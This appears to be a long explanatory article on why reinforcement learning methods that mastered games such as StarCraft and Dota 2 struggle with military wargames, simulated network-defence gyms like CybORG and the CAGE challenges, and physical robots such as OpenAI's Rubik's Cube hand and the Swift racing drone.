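| Four-legged robot | 12 | 999 | 788 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 934 | 103 |

With the other method, DMPO, the humanoid's score fell from 788 to about 1. The agents' actions were the same in both conditions, so a larger action space can't explain the losses. The size of the action space doesn't predict the difficulty of the original tasks very well either. The four-legged robot's actions have twice as many parts as the walker's, but it learned faster because it is more stable.

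The scores probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since neither learning method was designed for such conditions. But the combined test also left out safety limits and conflicting goals, and it ran entirely in a simulator, where the agents could practise for 30,000 episodes. That much practice would rarely be possible on a real machine. None of the tests included an action space that grows, for example when a robot gets a new tool. The paper mentions this only as a possible addition to the nine challenges.

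### From StarCraft to military wargames

Wargames are more open-ended than StarCraft but less so than real operations. Armed forces use wargames to test plans and equipment, and many run on computers. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory asked Goodman and colleagues whether the methods that had succeeded in StarCraft and Dota 2 were ready for wargames. The researchers compared several games with wargames on 14 features, including the number of actions, hidden information, chance, and the conditions for winning.

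StarCraft II and Dota 2 resembled wargames more closely than chess, Go or the Atari games did. StarCraft and wargames both have enormous numbers of possible orders, many units, and enemies that are hidden until someone gets close to them. The important differences were elsewhere:

- A StarCraft player wins or loses, while a wargame may award points for territory, losses and cost. If the weights are wrong, the agent may behave implausibly.
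- The goal in StarCraft stays the same. In a wargame, a commander who is trying to capture a town may receive an order to retreat and help elsewhere.
- StarCraft players start with similar resources and the same aim. The two sides in a wargame may have different equipment, positions and aims.
- A StarCraft player immediately sees whatever any unit sees. A real commander depends on reports, and a unit under fire may send only a rough estimate of the enemy's strength.

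AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could practise with all the maps, races and heroes they would later encounter. Goodman and colleagues therefore don't consider such agents suitable for completely new scenarios without further training.

They treat one requirement, a forward model, separately because it isn't strictly part of a game. A forward model is a program that computes the next situation from the current situation and an action. Every computer game contains one. If it is fast, an agent can play a huge number of games. If an agent can also copy it in the middle of a game, it can test a move on the copy before choosing one in the real game. Many planning programs work this way, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go.

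OpenAI Five learned without such copies, by playing each game from the start, so copying is useful but not essential. But all of the most impressive results that Goodman and colleagues reviewed required a large number of simulated games. Goodman and colleagues say that no forward model exists for self-driving cars, one of DeepMind's three examples. StarCraft's forward model is the game itself, whereas driving simulators only approximate what other drivers and pedestrians will do.

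### A command line is also a single interface

Everything an agent does in a game passes through one piece of software with a fixed format, but this alone doesn't seem to explain the success in games, because real-world interfaces can work the same way. A command line accepts text and returns text. A robot's motor controller may accept seven numbers, one for each joint, and return sensor readings. Both are simpler than the interfaces OpenAI and DeepMind had to build for the games.

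With *Universe* (2016), OpenAI tried to offer one interface for everything. An agent used a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. *Universe* could turn any existing program into an RL environment without access to the program's internals, and OpenAI released it with more than 1,000 environments. This general interface existed three years before the 2019 victories, but it didn't produce a general agent. For Dota 2, OpenAI went back to a special interface that reads the game's internal data. The *Universe* example shows that a shared format isn't sufficient, although it isn't a clean test, because learning methods were weaker in 2016 and screens are hard to learn from.

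The objection is right about the format, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs more than a format. In symbols, its environment consists of

$$(\mathcal{O},\; \mathcal{A},\; P,\; r,\; \mu)$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions. $P$ gives the probabilities of what follows each action, $r$ is the reward, and $\mu$ describes the starting situations to which "reset" returns. An interface defines only $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{A}$, but a game also contains programs for $P$, $r$, and $\mu$. Connecting an agent to a game therefore supplies all five at once, which makes it easy to mistake what the game provides for part of the interface.

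Suppose someone connects an agent to a company's mail server through a command line. The server responds to each command, but the agent can learn $P$ only by acting on the real server, at its normal speed. The server doesn't compute $r$, because it has no measure of how well the agent has done its job. It also can't restore $\mu$. An administrator can recover the disk from a backup, but customers will still remember the emails they have read. If the agent controls a robot, gravity and friction determine what follows each movement, and a person has to reset the scene by putting the cups back on the table and replacing the broken ones.

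*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a US Army research effort to train an artificial commander. The researchers needed a simulator that had an API, ran faster than real time, could run in many copies, varied the conditions at random, and represented combat realistically. They found no simulator with all five features, so they adapted StarCraft II and a military simulator.

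Goecks and colleagues also report that earlier military planning software worked well once someone had defined the problem precisely, but that every new type of equipment or new tactic required long and expensive manual changes. They hope that RL can avoid this by learning from experience. However, they also cite Walsh and colleagues, who compared ten games with ten military tasks and concluded that the two are very different, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

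The objection is harder to answer for computers than for robots. Engineers can package a computer's software, including its command line, in containers like the ones OpenAI used for Universe, then run thousands of copies and reset each at will. Commands have their real effects because the software is real. The container lacks the people who use the computer, so builders of simulated networks have to write programs that stand in for employees and attackers. A robot arm has no such exact copy, so its simulator has to approximate even the friction between a gripper and a cup.

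## Training agents to defend simulated computer networks

A network defender has to stop an intruder from spreading from one machine to the next. Both sides have many options, neither sees everything the other does, and an early mistake may only show much later. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) compare this contest with StarCraft, which has $10^{26}$ possible actions. They consider RL a natural choice for training defenders because RL agents have beaten people at such games.

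They also give reasons to doubt the comparison. StarCraft has one set of rules and one way to win, while organisations want different things from their networks and attackers keep looking for new moves. Training takes thousands to millions of games that start from a known state, and nobody can reset a company's live network that often.

A year earlier, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute had assessed the field by interviewing 23 experts, reviewing the literature and running some of the existing agents. They concluded that learned network defenders were closer to cart-pole than to Go or Dota 2, that nobody had put one into operation, and that success was years away and not guaranteed.

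### A network of thirteen computers

Most of this research uses CybORG, a simulator from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. PySC2 connects agents to an existing game, but CybORG's developers had to write the simulation as well as the interface. CybORG records each simulated computer's address, connections, running programs and intruders, and updates these records whenever an agent acts.

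The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), an international partnership of defence researchers, built the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges, a series of competitions, on CybORG. The second ran from April to July 2022, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page. Its network has 13 computers in three groups separated by firewalls. The first group has five computers belonging to ordinary users, the second has three company servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three other computers and the operational server that the attacker is targeting.

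For each computer, the defender observes the attacker's latest activity there (none, a scan or a break-in) and how much control the attacker seems to have. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes encoding this in four bits per computer, or 52 in total. CSET counts 62 observed values, the same as the number of inputs to the winning agent's network, so the winners presumably added ten of their own.

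The defender can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or choose a computer and do one of these things to it:

- **Analyse** it for signs of an intruder.
- **Remove** malicious programs that the defender knows about.
- **Restore** it to a clean state, which throws out any intruder.
- **Set up a decoy**, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time.

There are several kinds of decoy, and CSET counts 158 possible actions in all. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) counts 145, exactly one fewer per computer. Both totals are less than half of the 361 moves available on an empty Go board.

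The winning team, CardiffUni, considered only 36 of these actions. It used a pair of small networks for each of two attackers, one to choose the action and another with a single output, presumably a critic. With 62 inputs and 64 units in the middle layer, the number of weights is

$$2 \times \big[(63 \times 64 + 65 \times 36) + (63 \times 64 + 65)\big] = 20{,}938$$

OpenAI Five's neural network has 159 million weights, about 7,600 times as many as the defending agent's, and a typical cart-pole agent has 450. The defending agent's small neural network suggests that its task is much simpler than Dota 2, though the size isn't a fault if the agent wins.

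### A game of up to 100 steps

Apple entered six agents in the second challenge, whose games Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) describe in *Beyond CAGE*. Each game lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps. The defender faces one of three scripted attackers without being told which. "BLine" has prior knowledge of the network and goes straight for the operational server, "Meander" has to explore and takes over one group of computers before moving to the next, and the third does nothing. Simulated users also set off false alarms.

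A game against BLine might go like this:

1. "Reset" creates the network, with the attacker already in control of one user's computer.
2. The attacker looks for other machines, and the next observation shows a scan. The defender puts a decoy on a server that the attacker is likely to try.
3. The attacker tries to break into the server. If it falls for the decoy, it has wasted a step. Otherwise the server's four bits change.
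4. The defender can analyse the server, which uses up a step, or restore it at once.
5. After every step, the simulator updates its records and returns a new observation and a reward.

The reward is never above zero. Leaving out the extra penalty for disrupting the operational server, it has roughly this form:

$$r_t = -\sum_i w_i\, c_{i,t} \;-\; \kappa\, n_t$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance of computer $i$, $c_{i,t}$ is the attacker's level of control over it, $\kappa$ is the penalty for a restoration, and $n_t$ is 1 if the defender has just ordered a restoration and 0 otherwise. Suppose the defender loses 0.1 points per step when the attacker fully controls a user's computer, 1 point per step when the attacker fully controls a server, and 1 point for each restoration. Restoring the server is worthwhile if it keeps the attacker out for more than one step. Restoring the user's computer is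 worthwhile only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps, unless the attacker would have used it to reach a server.

A defender that did nothing lost an average of 1,134 points to BLine in 100 steps. One that followed a simple rule of restoring computers lost 184, and Apple's best entry lost 11.5. That entry came second in the competition, scoring −57.14 in total across all attackers and game lengths, compared with the winner's −54.57.

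Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that detected everything without false alarms and knew which attacker it was facing. It scored −54.73 in total, barely better than their best entry. Hidden information is one of the main similarities between network defence and StarCraft, but it made almost no difference in this gym, probably because the attackers were so predictable.

### What the gym leaves out

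CSET illustrates the size of the real problem with ten computers that each run ten programs with ten security settings. Changing one setting is one action, so there are

$$10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$$

possible actions. That is still far fewer than the thousands OpenAI Five chose from at each step. The combinations are another matter, since even if every setting can only be on or off, the network has $2^{1000}$ possible configurations, or about $10^{301}$. But an agent that changes one setting at a time never has to choose among all of those at once. Palmer and colleagues, who surveyed methods for large action spaces in network defence in 2023, recommended dividing actions into parts and eliminating useless ones, among other techniques. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had already used similar ideas.

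Many of these settings are unrelated, like a password rule and a backup schedule, and this makes learning harder than their number does. Someone who builds a simulated training environment also has to program each setting's effect.

CSET compared the actions in four of the gyms with two lists that security professionals use, to estimate how much the gyms covered. OpenC2 is a standard vocabulary of defensive commands, and ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers try to achieve. The gyms included only a small fraction of the possible types of action. CSET warns that even this comparison overstates their coverage, because each entry on the lists stands for many different actions. OpenC2's "set", for example, covers changing any value or configuration, so all 1,000 changes in the example above would count as one entry.

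The defender in the second CAGE challenge can't take basic steps such as installing a security update or disconnecting a computer from the network. In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added actions for patching, disconnecting and reconnecting computers, and removed the decoys. Their agent learned about as well as before.

Adding updates to the simulation required inventing a rule for what an update does. Each computer has a "patch score" from 0 to 1, which is the probability that an attack on it fails. An update raises the score by 0.3, and an attack lowers it by 0.35, partly so that the defender can't make a computer invulnerable by updating it repeatedly. Real updates don't wear off when someone attacks. An agent trained with this rule may learn to keep repeating updates, which would be useless on a real computer.

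Such choices also affect what the defender can observe. Oesch and colleagues note that CybORG's defender sees every action the attacker takes by default. They replaced this with detection odds they considered realistic, such as 50 per cent for a new user account and 5 per cent for a new session, and found that the odds considerably affected how well agents did. An agent trained with the wrong odds may fail on a real network.

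### Swapping two servers

Before worrying about real networks, Wolk and colleagues tested whether their agents could cope with small changes to the simulated one. In one test, they swapped two company servers, so that each took the other's place in the list of observations. In another, they left the computers alone but gave the attacker more routes from the users' computers to the servers. These are the totals for four of their six agents:

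| Agent | Original network | Servers swapped | More routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of seven networks | −58.6 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| One network, trained in stages | −69.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| One network, carefully tuned | −73.4 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Separate choice of action and target | −120.2 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The voting agent lost more than three times as many points after the swap. Each bit in its observation always refers to the same computer, so it had learned facts about individual computers, including which decoys work on them, and the swap made those facts wrong.

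The agents still did far better than the simple restoring rule, which scored −824 in total on the original network and about the same on the altered ones. Wolk and colleagues think a swap like this is unlikely in practice, because defenders usually know what their servers are. They consider overlooked routes much more likely, and those lowered the agents' scores less.

Five of the six trained agents also did worse, by 11 to 65 per cent, when the researchers altered Meander so that it sometimes wasted a turn attacking a computer it already controlled. This was probably because the new attacker also returned to computers it had lost, which the old one never did. Defenders that did nothing, acted at random or followed the restoring rule all did better against this clumsier attacker. The best entry's score fell by only about seven points per game, so the agents hadn't failed completely, but they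 had clearly adapted to the behaviour of two scripted attackers.

### From simulated to running machines

An emulated network runs real software on virtual computers, so it is more realistic but much slower than a simulated one. Wolk and colleagues report that an attacker's training episode took 20 to 30 minutes in CyGIL, a Canadian training environment of this kind. At that speed, a million episodes would take 38 to 57 years on one copy of the network. CSET measured about 4 milliseconds per step for CybORG and the second challenge's winning agent together, so a million games of 100 steps would take about five days.

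As a compromise, researchers usually train agents in a simulator and test them on an emulated network. CSLE, another research platform, first measures how an emulated network behaves and then uses the resulting statistics in its simulator. Agents can lose some performance in the transfer even when the emulator is built to match the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a success rate of only 66 per cent for CybORG's original transfer test.

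Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents for 2 million steps in simulation, then tested them in a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attack and defence, with 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent could shut down a machine, cut its connections to other parts of the network, or wait. At that pace, the 2 million training steps would have taken almost two years in the cyber range.

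The agents received a database of facts about the network, such as which machines were connected and where something suspicious had happened. The policy evaluates each machine by its type and connections rather than its position in a list, so it can handle machines being added or removed, much as AlphaStar could handle a changing list of units. Randomly removing some of three machines had no significant effect on the results.

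The researchers ran 134 two-hour episodes with automated defenders, and five people with experience in analysing logs did the same task. These are the average costs with simulated employees present, where lower is better:

| Defender | Attacker that explores | Attacker on a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| RL, trained without false alarms | 14,270 | 13,205 |
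| RL, trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The agent trained with false alarms beat the fixed rule in both cases, which is a success for such a simplified simulator. But against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to smaller losses than any automated defender, and slightly smaller losses than the human defenders. This attacker took over few valuable machines, so needless shutdowns did more damage than the attack.

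The people had the same two commands as the agents. Against the exploring attacker, almost four-fifths of the better agent's extra cost came from its own shutdowns and blocks. Its simulator had produced false alarms at a rate of 1 per cent for each type of attack step, while the actual rate with employees present was 3.3 per cent. The difference in information may also have mattered, because the people could browse the alerts on a dashboard, while the agents received them sorted into just 11 types of attack step. The comparison included only five people, which is too few to tell how much each of these factors explains.

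Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender on an emulated network of eight computers instead of a simulator. The defender acts every five seconds in episodes of about eight minutes, so eight copies of the network running for three days could complete at most about 4,100 episodes. To compensate, the agent learned a model of how the network responds and did most of its practice inside that model. It lost 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker and 38 against a reckless one, while a rule-based defender lost 138 and 88.

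This is good evidence that a defender can learn from far less experience than OpenAI Five had. But the training had help that wouldn't be available on a real network. The researchers told the system what the attacker had done so that it could learn to predict the next move, and they used the same two scripted attackers for training and testing.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has also funded trials on physical equipment. In one, researchers had an agent defend a test bed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops against a real attack. The agent responded at machine speed, with measures comparable to a human defender's. The trial showed that an agent trained in a simulation can act on real machines, but it didn't establish how often the agent would succeed.

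### Choosing what to penalise

If a defender's only goal is to keep malicious software off every computer, it can succeed by turning them all off, as CSET points out. Gym designers therefore also penalise disruption, and have to decide how heavily. Nyberg and colleagues had an outside party rate the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each machine from 1 to 5. For each step a machine is shut down, the defender loses points equal to its availability rating, and half as many if the machine is only cut off. When the researchers recalculated the results with other weights, they found that the penalty for attacks would have to be about 30 per cent higher before any agent was worth using against the direct attacker.

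The fourth CAGE challenge bases its reward on the work of simulated users. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* description, each game has phases in which different parts of the network have priority, so the defenders' goals change between phases. This scoring is closer to what organisations want than a fixed value for each computer, but it is harder to interpret.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that part of the score depends on a quirk of the interface. Actions in this challenge can take several steps, and the simulator silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy. If the discarded order was to restore a computer, the simulator still deducts a point from the team's score. The challenge's reward tables don't mention this deduction, and the standard observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy.

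The two best-known defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, use their own extra code to get this information. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL, it lost another 146 points per game, even though every action carried out on the network stayed the same. With the check on, H-MARL loses about 51 fewer points than KEEP, and lower penalties for restorations account for 40 of those points. Scores also vary by chance. The same KEEP policy's 100-game average differed by up to 15 points between runs, while less than 5 points separated first and second place in the official ranking.

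In StarCraft, a clumsy order affects the result only if it contributes to a defeat. In a simulated network, a defending agent's score is the sum of penalties that someone chose, so ranking agents by score may reflect those choices more than how well the agents protect a network.

### Slower actions and messier data

*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a gym with several features missing from the early CAGE challenges. Three agents defend different zones of a network, and their actions take time. Suppose an attacker starts breaking into a computer, which takes five steps. If a defender orders the computer isolated two steps later, the isolation takes effect after one more step and the break-in fails. The gym writes imitation Windows log entries, mixes in harmless ones, and condenses them into 128 numbers for the defenders, who don't get a table showing which computers the attacker controls.

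Each agent chooses one of 32 action types and one of 100 targets, which makes 3,200 combinations. Most are placeholders that an action mask rules out. Defenders have 16 action types and a network has 15 to 30 active computers, so a defender has at most 480 meaningful combinations.

In the ransomware scenario, a defender earns 5 points for isolating a computer that the attacker controls and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If $p$ is the probability that the attacker controls it, and the small cost of the action is left out, isolation pays when

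$$5p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

A company might accept that threshold for an office laptop but not for its payment system.

*NetForge RL* can run 250,000 steps per second on a laptop-class processor, but only in a reduced version that replaces the log data with a single alert level for each computer. The full version runs about 144 steps per second. Oesch and colleagues trained one of their agents for 100 million steps, which would take less than seven minutes in the reduced version and eight days in the full one. Agents trained in the reduced version can't transfer even to the full version, because the two provide different observations. Jankowski hasn't compared either version with a real network.

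*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated network that researchers at the defence company Thales built with uses such as NATO's protected networks in mind. The researchers haven't yet trained an RL defender in it. They first tested a neural network that sorts traffic into harmless activity and four stages of an attack.

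The classifier worked well on traffic like its training data, but its detection collapsed when the mix of traffic changed. The mix changed because web browsers kept requesting an address that the internal server couldn't find, and these requests grew to about nine-tenths of all traffic. An RL defender that relies on such a classifier would receive bad observations, even if it had learned to act well on good ones.

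Martinez and colleagues use a language model to make training more efficient. When an attacker spreads to a new computer during training, their system records the situation, and every ten rounds it queries the language model about which computers to analyse, clean or restore. The agent chooses its own actions but gets up to 0.01 extra points when its choice matches the advice. After training, the agent works without the language model.

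In the second CAGE challenge, this agent lost 61 points per game to BLine after 100,000 steps of training, while an agent trained without advice lost 90. After 300,000 steps, the advised agent lost 18 and the other lost 22. Against Meander, the final difference was under two points. Apple's best entry from 2022 had lost fewer points in games of the same length, about 12 to BLine and 19 to Meander, though the training differed too much for a fair comparison. The advice helped the agent learn faster, but there is no sign that it produced a better defender than earlier methods.

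### The 2023 assessment three years later

CSET's main finding about deployment still seems to hold. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through RL. Organisations do automate some responses, but they use playbooks, which are fixed rules for isolating or resetting a computer when a known warning sign appears.

One technical point in the assessment is out of date. In 2023, CSET was unsure how a trained agent could cope with devices joining or leaving the network, because the shape of the agent's neural network fixed the number of devices it could handle. Nyberg and colleagues have since solved this for machines of known types. Adding new kinds of action is still difficult. Oesch and colleagues say it usually means retraining the whole agent, whereas OpenAI's surgery at least let training continue from the existing neural network.

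CSET also expected that many specialised agents would have to share the defence of a network. The fourth CAGE challenge and *NetForge RL* both use teams of agents, but each agent handles a whole zone and does several kinds of work there. CSET's other concern was that a network might change too much during ten months of training, the time OpenAI Five needed. Du and Kiekintveld have reduced training time to three days, but for a network of eight computers and two attackers that never change their methods.

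## Why physical machines are harder to train than game players

Each action a racing drone takes consists of only four numbers: the total thrust of its propellers and how fast it should rotate about each of three axes. A two-armed robot, like the one the company Physical Intelligence taught to fold laundry, needs 14 numbers, for six joints and a gripper on each arm. Actions with similar numbers usually have similar effects, which isn't true of similar commands typed into a terminal.

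The count can still look large on paper. OpenAI's robot hand of 2019 has 20 joints that motors can move, and its agent chose among 11 settings for each, which makes

$$11^{20} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{20}$$

possible actions at each step. But the network needed just 220 outputs, because it chose the setting for each joint separately, much as OpenAI Five chose the parts of its actions.

The difficulty for a physical machine comes after it has chosen an action, when it touches something. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that control robots. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* quotes DeepMind's results for a five-fingered hand, which succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. The robot and its possible actions were the same in both tasks, but a hand can loosen a bulb with a sloppy grip, while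 screwing one in requires keeping the bulb straight as it turns.

Moving objects add a timing problem. A robot arm that reacts late will miss a rolling tomato even if it chose the right movement for where the tomato was. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), the baseline model for a robot arm succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when the objects stood still and 29 per cent when they moved, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

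The machine also changes. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe how the tendons that move OpenAI's hand kept breaking. The researchers fitted a larger pulley for the wrist tendon, which more than tripled the tendon's life, and limited the force of every motor. An agent trained for the older version of the hand, with its network unchanged, then turned a block to the required position an average of 4 times in a row, compared with 19 before.

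### Practising with the wrong physics

OpenAI's hand acts 12.5 times a second, and nobody can speed it up or run a thousand copies of it cheaply. Researchers therefore often train an agent in a simulator and then transfer it to the machine. The agent usually does worse there, and this loss is called the sim-to-real gap. Akkaya and colleagues proceeded like this:

1. **Build a simulator.** They modelled a Rubik's Cube as 26 separate pieces in MuJoCo, a program that computes how objects move and collide. They also sent the same commands to the real and the simulated hand and adjusted the simulation until the joints moved alike. This revealed, for example, that the real fingers bend at one joint before the next, so they added simulated tendons and pulleys.
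2. **Vary the physics.** Each practice episode had slightly different friction, gravity, delays, sensor noise and so on. This is domain randomisation.
3. **Train.** The agent practised in all these versions of the world and learned to do well in them on average.
4. **Transfer.** The researchers connected the trained network to the real hand without training it any further.
5. **Measure the gap.** They gave the agent the same task in the simulator and on the real hand and compared the results.

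Domain randomisation changes what the agent is trying to maximise. If $\lambda$ is the list of physical properties and $P_\phi$ is the range from which the simulator draws them, the goal becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P_\phi}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\lambda}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right]$$

An agent that can handle both a heavy, slippery cube and a light, sticky one may also be able to handle a real one, so no single $\lambda$ has to match reality exactly. The agent doesn't receive $\lambda$, so it uses a recurrent memory to work out from the cube's movements what kind of cube it is holding.

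Someone has to choose the ranges, though. If they are too narrow, the real hand may lie outside them, and if they are too wide from the start, the agent learns slowly or not at all. OpenAI had previously spent months adjusting them by hand. For the cube, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Each property started at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand. The system regularly set one property to the edge of its current range and measured the agent's average performance $\bar p$ there. For an upper limit $\phi_i$, the rule was

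$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_{\text{high}} \\ \phi_i - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_{\text{low}} \end{cases}$$

The simulated conditions therefore became more varied only as fast as the agent could learn to handle them. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (about 9.8 on Earth), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

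To measure the gap, the researchers used an easier task than the Rubik's Cube, turning a plain block to one required position after another. An attempt ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. These are the average numbers of successes:

| How the physics varied in training | Simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
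| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two agents performed almost equally well in the simulator, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. The fixed ranges came from the earlier version of the hand and had not been adjusted for the new one, so people could probably have set better ranges with more work. Each figure for the real hand also comes from only ten attempts. Even so, a good score in a simulator is clearly weak evidence of how well an agent will control a real machine.

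The gap was even wider for the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. When the researchers trained it without varying the lighting, colours and camera angles, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in the simulator and 129 degrees in reality. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI trained the hand with the same software (Rapid) and learning method (PPO) as OpenAI Five. Training used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Over several months, the agent collected about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of Dota 2.

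An ordinary program worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the agent learned only to carry them out with one hand. It needed only two skills, turning the top face and flipping the cube to put a different face on top. It earned reward for getting closer to the next position, gained 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

Akkaya and colleagues started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it but easier to set up. The full sequence took 43 flips and turns. In ten attempts, the best agent got at least halfway six times and finished twice. An agent trained with fixed ranges averaged fewer than two moves.

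The best agent also relied on equipment that a person wouldn't need. A motion-capture system tracked its fingertips, and a modified cube sent the angles of its faces over Bluetooth. When the agent had to rely on cameras for those angles, it got halfway in two of ten attempts and never finished.

A success rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the hand was clumsy. If all 43 moves are equally difficult and $p$ is the chance that one succeeds, then

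$$p^{43} = 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.963$$

The robot hand got each move right about 96 per cent of the time. To finish nine attempts out of ten, it would have to get 99.76 per cent of moves right, or make about one-fifteenth as many mistakes. OpenAI Five could waste hundreds of its 20,000 steps in a game and still win, but dropping the cube once ended the hand's attempt.

The agent adapted to the cube it was holding. In simulated tests, it took about 1.6 seconds less per flip after some practice than on its first flip, and it was most likely to fail early on. When the researchers disabled a joint mid-attempt, failures rose sharply and then became rarer again. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, so it must have stored what it learned about the hand in its memory.

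### Machines that reinforcement learning has mastered

Drone racing is the clearest success so far. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour, guided by video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced against three human champions. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, beat each champion several times and flew the fastest race by half a second.

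Its policy is a tiny network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's own motion, the position of the next gate and the previous action. The reward has roughly this form:

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + r_t^{\text{view}} + r_t^{\text{smooth}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate, so the drone earns reward whenever it gets closer. The second term rewards it for keeping the gate on camera, and the third encourages smooth control. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the episode. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps in total, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

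To make their simulator match reality more closely, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone for about 50 seconds and recorded where its sensors misjudged its position and where it accelerated differently than in the simulator. They added these errors to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. OpenAI had instead varied the physics in its simulator at random.

In simulated tests with realistic air resistance or sensor noise, an agent trained with domain randomisation couldn't complete a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. The other methods got further round the track when given the same model of sensor noise, but only Swift finished reliably. For one drone on one known track, measuring the errors seems to work better than preparing for every possible error.

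However, Swift depends on that track. It may fail if the lighting changes, and it can't continue after a crash, whereas human pilots often do. It also receives no information about its opponent, and collisions with the other drone caused four of its ten defeats. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary by Guido de Croon, who adds wind and poorly marked gates to the unsolved problems.

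A second success comes from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to control all the magnetic coils of the tokamak at EPFL, a Swiss university. The agent received 90 measurements and adjusted the coils to give the plasma a required shape, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022). After training in a simulator, it produced several shapes on the real machine, including a snowflake and two separate plasmas at once. Few research centres have a working tokamak, according to EPFL, so learning by trial and error on the real one was impractical.

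Drone racing and plasma control are both narrow tasks. Like StarCraft II and Dota 2, they have a good simulator and a score that a program can compute. Both also involve avoiding contact, which may matter as much. A drone that touches something has usually failed, and the magnetic fields exist to keep the plasma off the walls. Air resistance changes smoothly with speed, so a few seconds of flight reveal a lot about it, whereas the force between a finger and a cube appears or vanishes when either of them shifts by a fraction of a millimetre. The Rubik's Cube task also has a clear score, and its agent had far more practice than Swift, the drone agent, but the task consists almost entirely of contact.

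### Learning on the robot itself

Nobody has an accurate simulator for crumpled shirts or for cardboard that sticks together. For such tasks, many researchers now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers usually adapt a VLA to a robot by having it imitate people, but RL on working robots has recently become practical at scale.

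Its main example is π∗0.6, a model from Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained it as follows:

1. **Demonstrations.** People steer robots by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them. It starts with tens of thousands of hours of recordings from many robots and tasks, then gets demonstrations of the task it is to learn.
2. **Attempts.** The robot tries the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
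3. **Corrections.** In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot is about to make a serious mistake and shows how to recover.
4. **Evaluation.** A critic learns to predict how far each moment is from success. If an action brought success closer than the critic expected, it has a positive advantage.
5. **Retraining.** The model learns from all the recordings, including the bad ones, but each action now carries the label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Corrections always count as positive. When the robot works, it receives the positive label and so produces the better kind of action.

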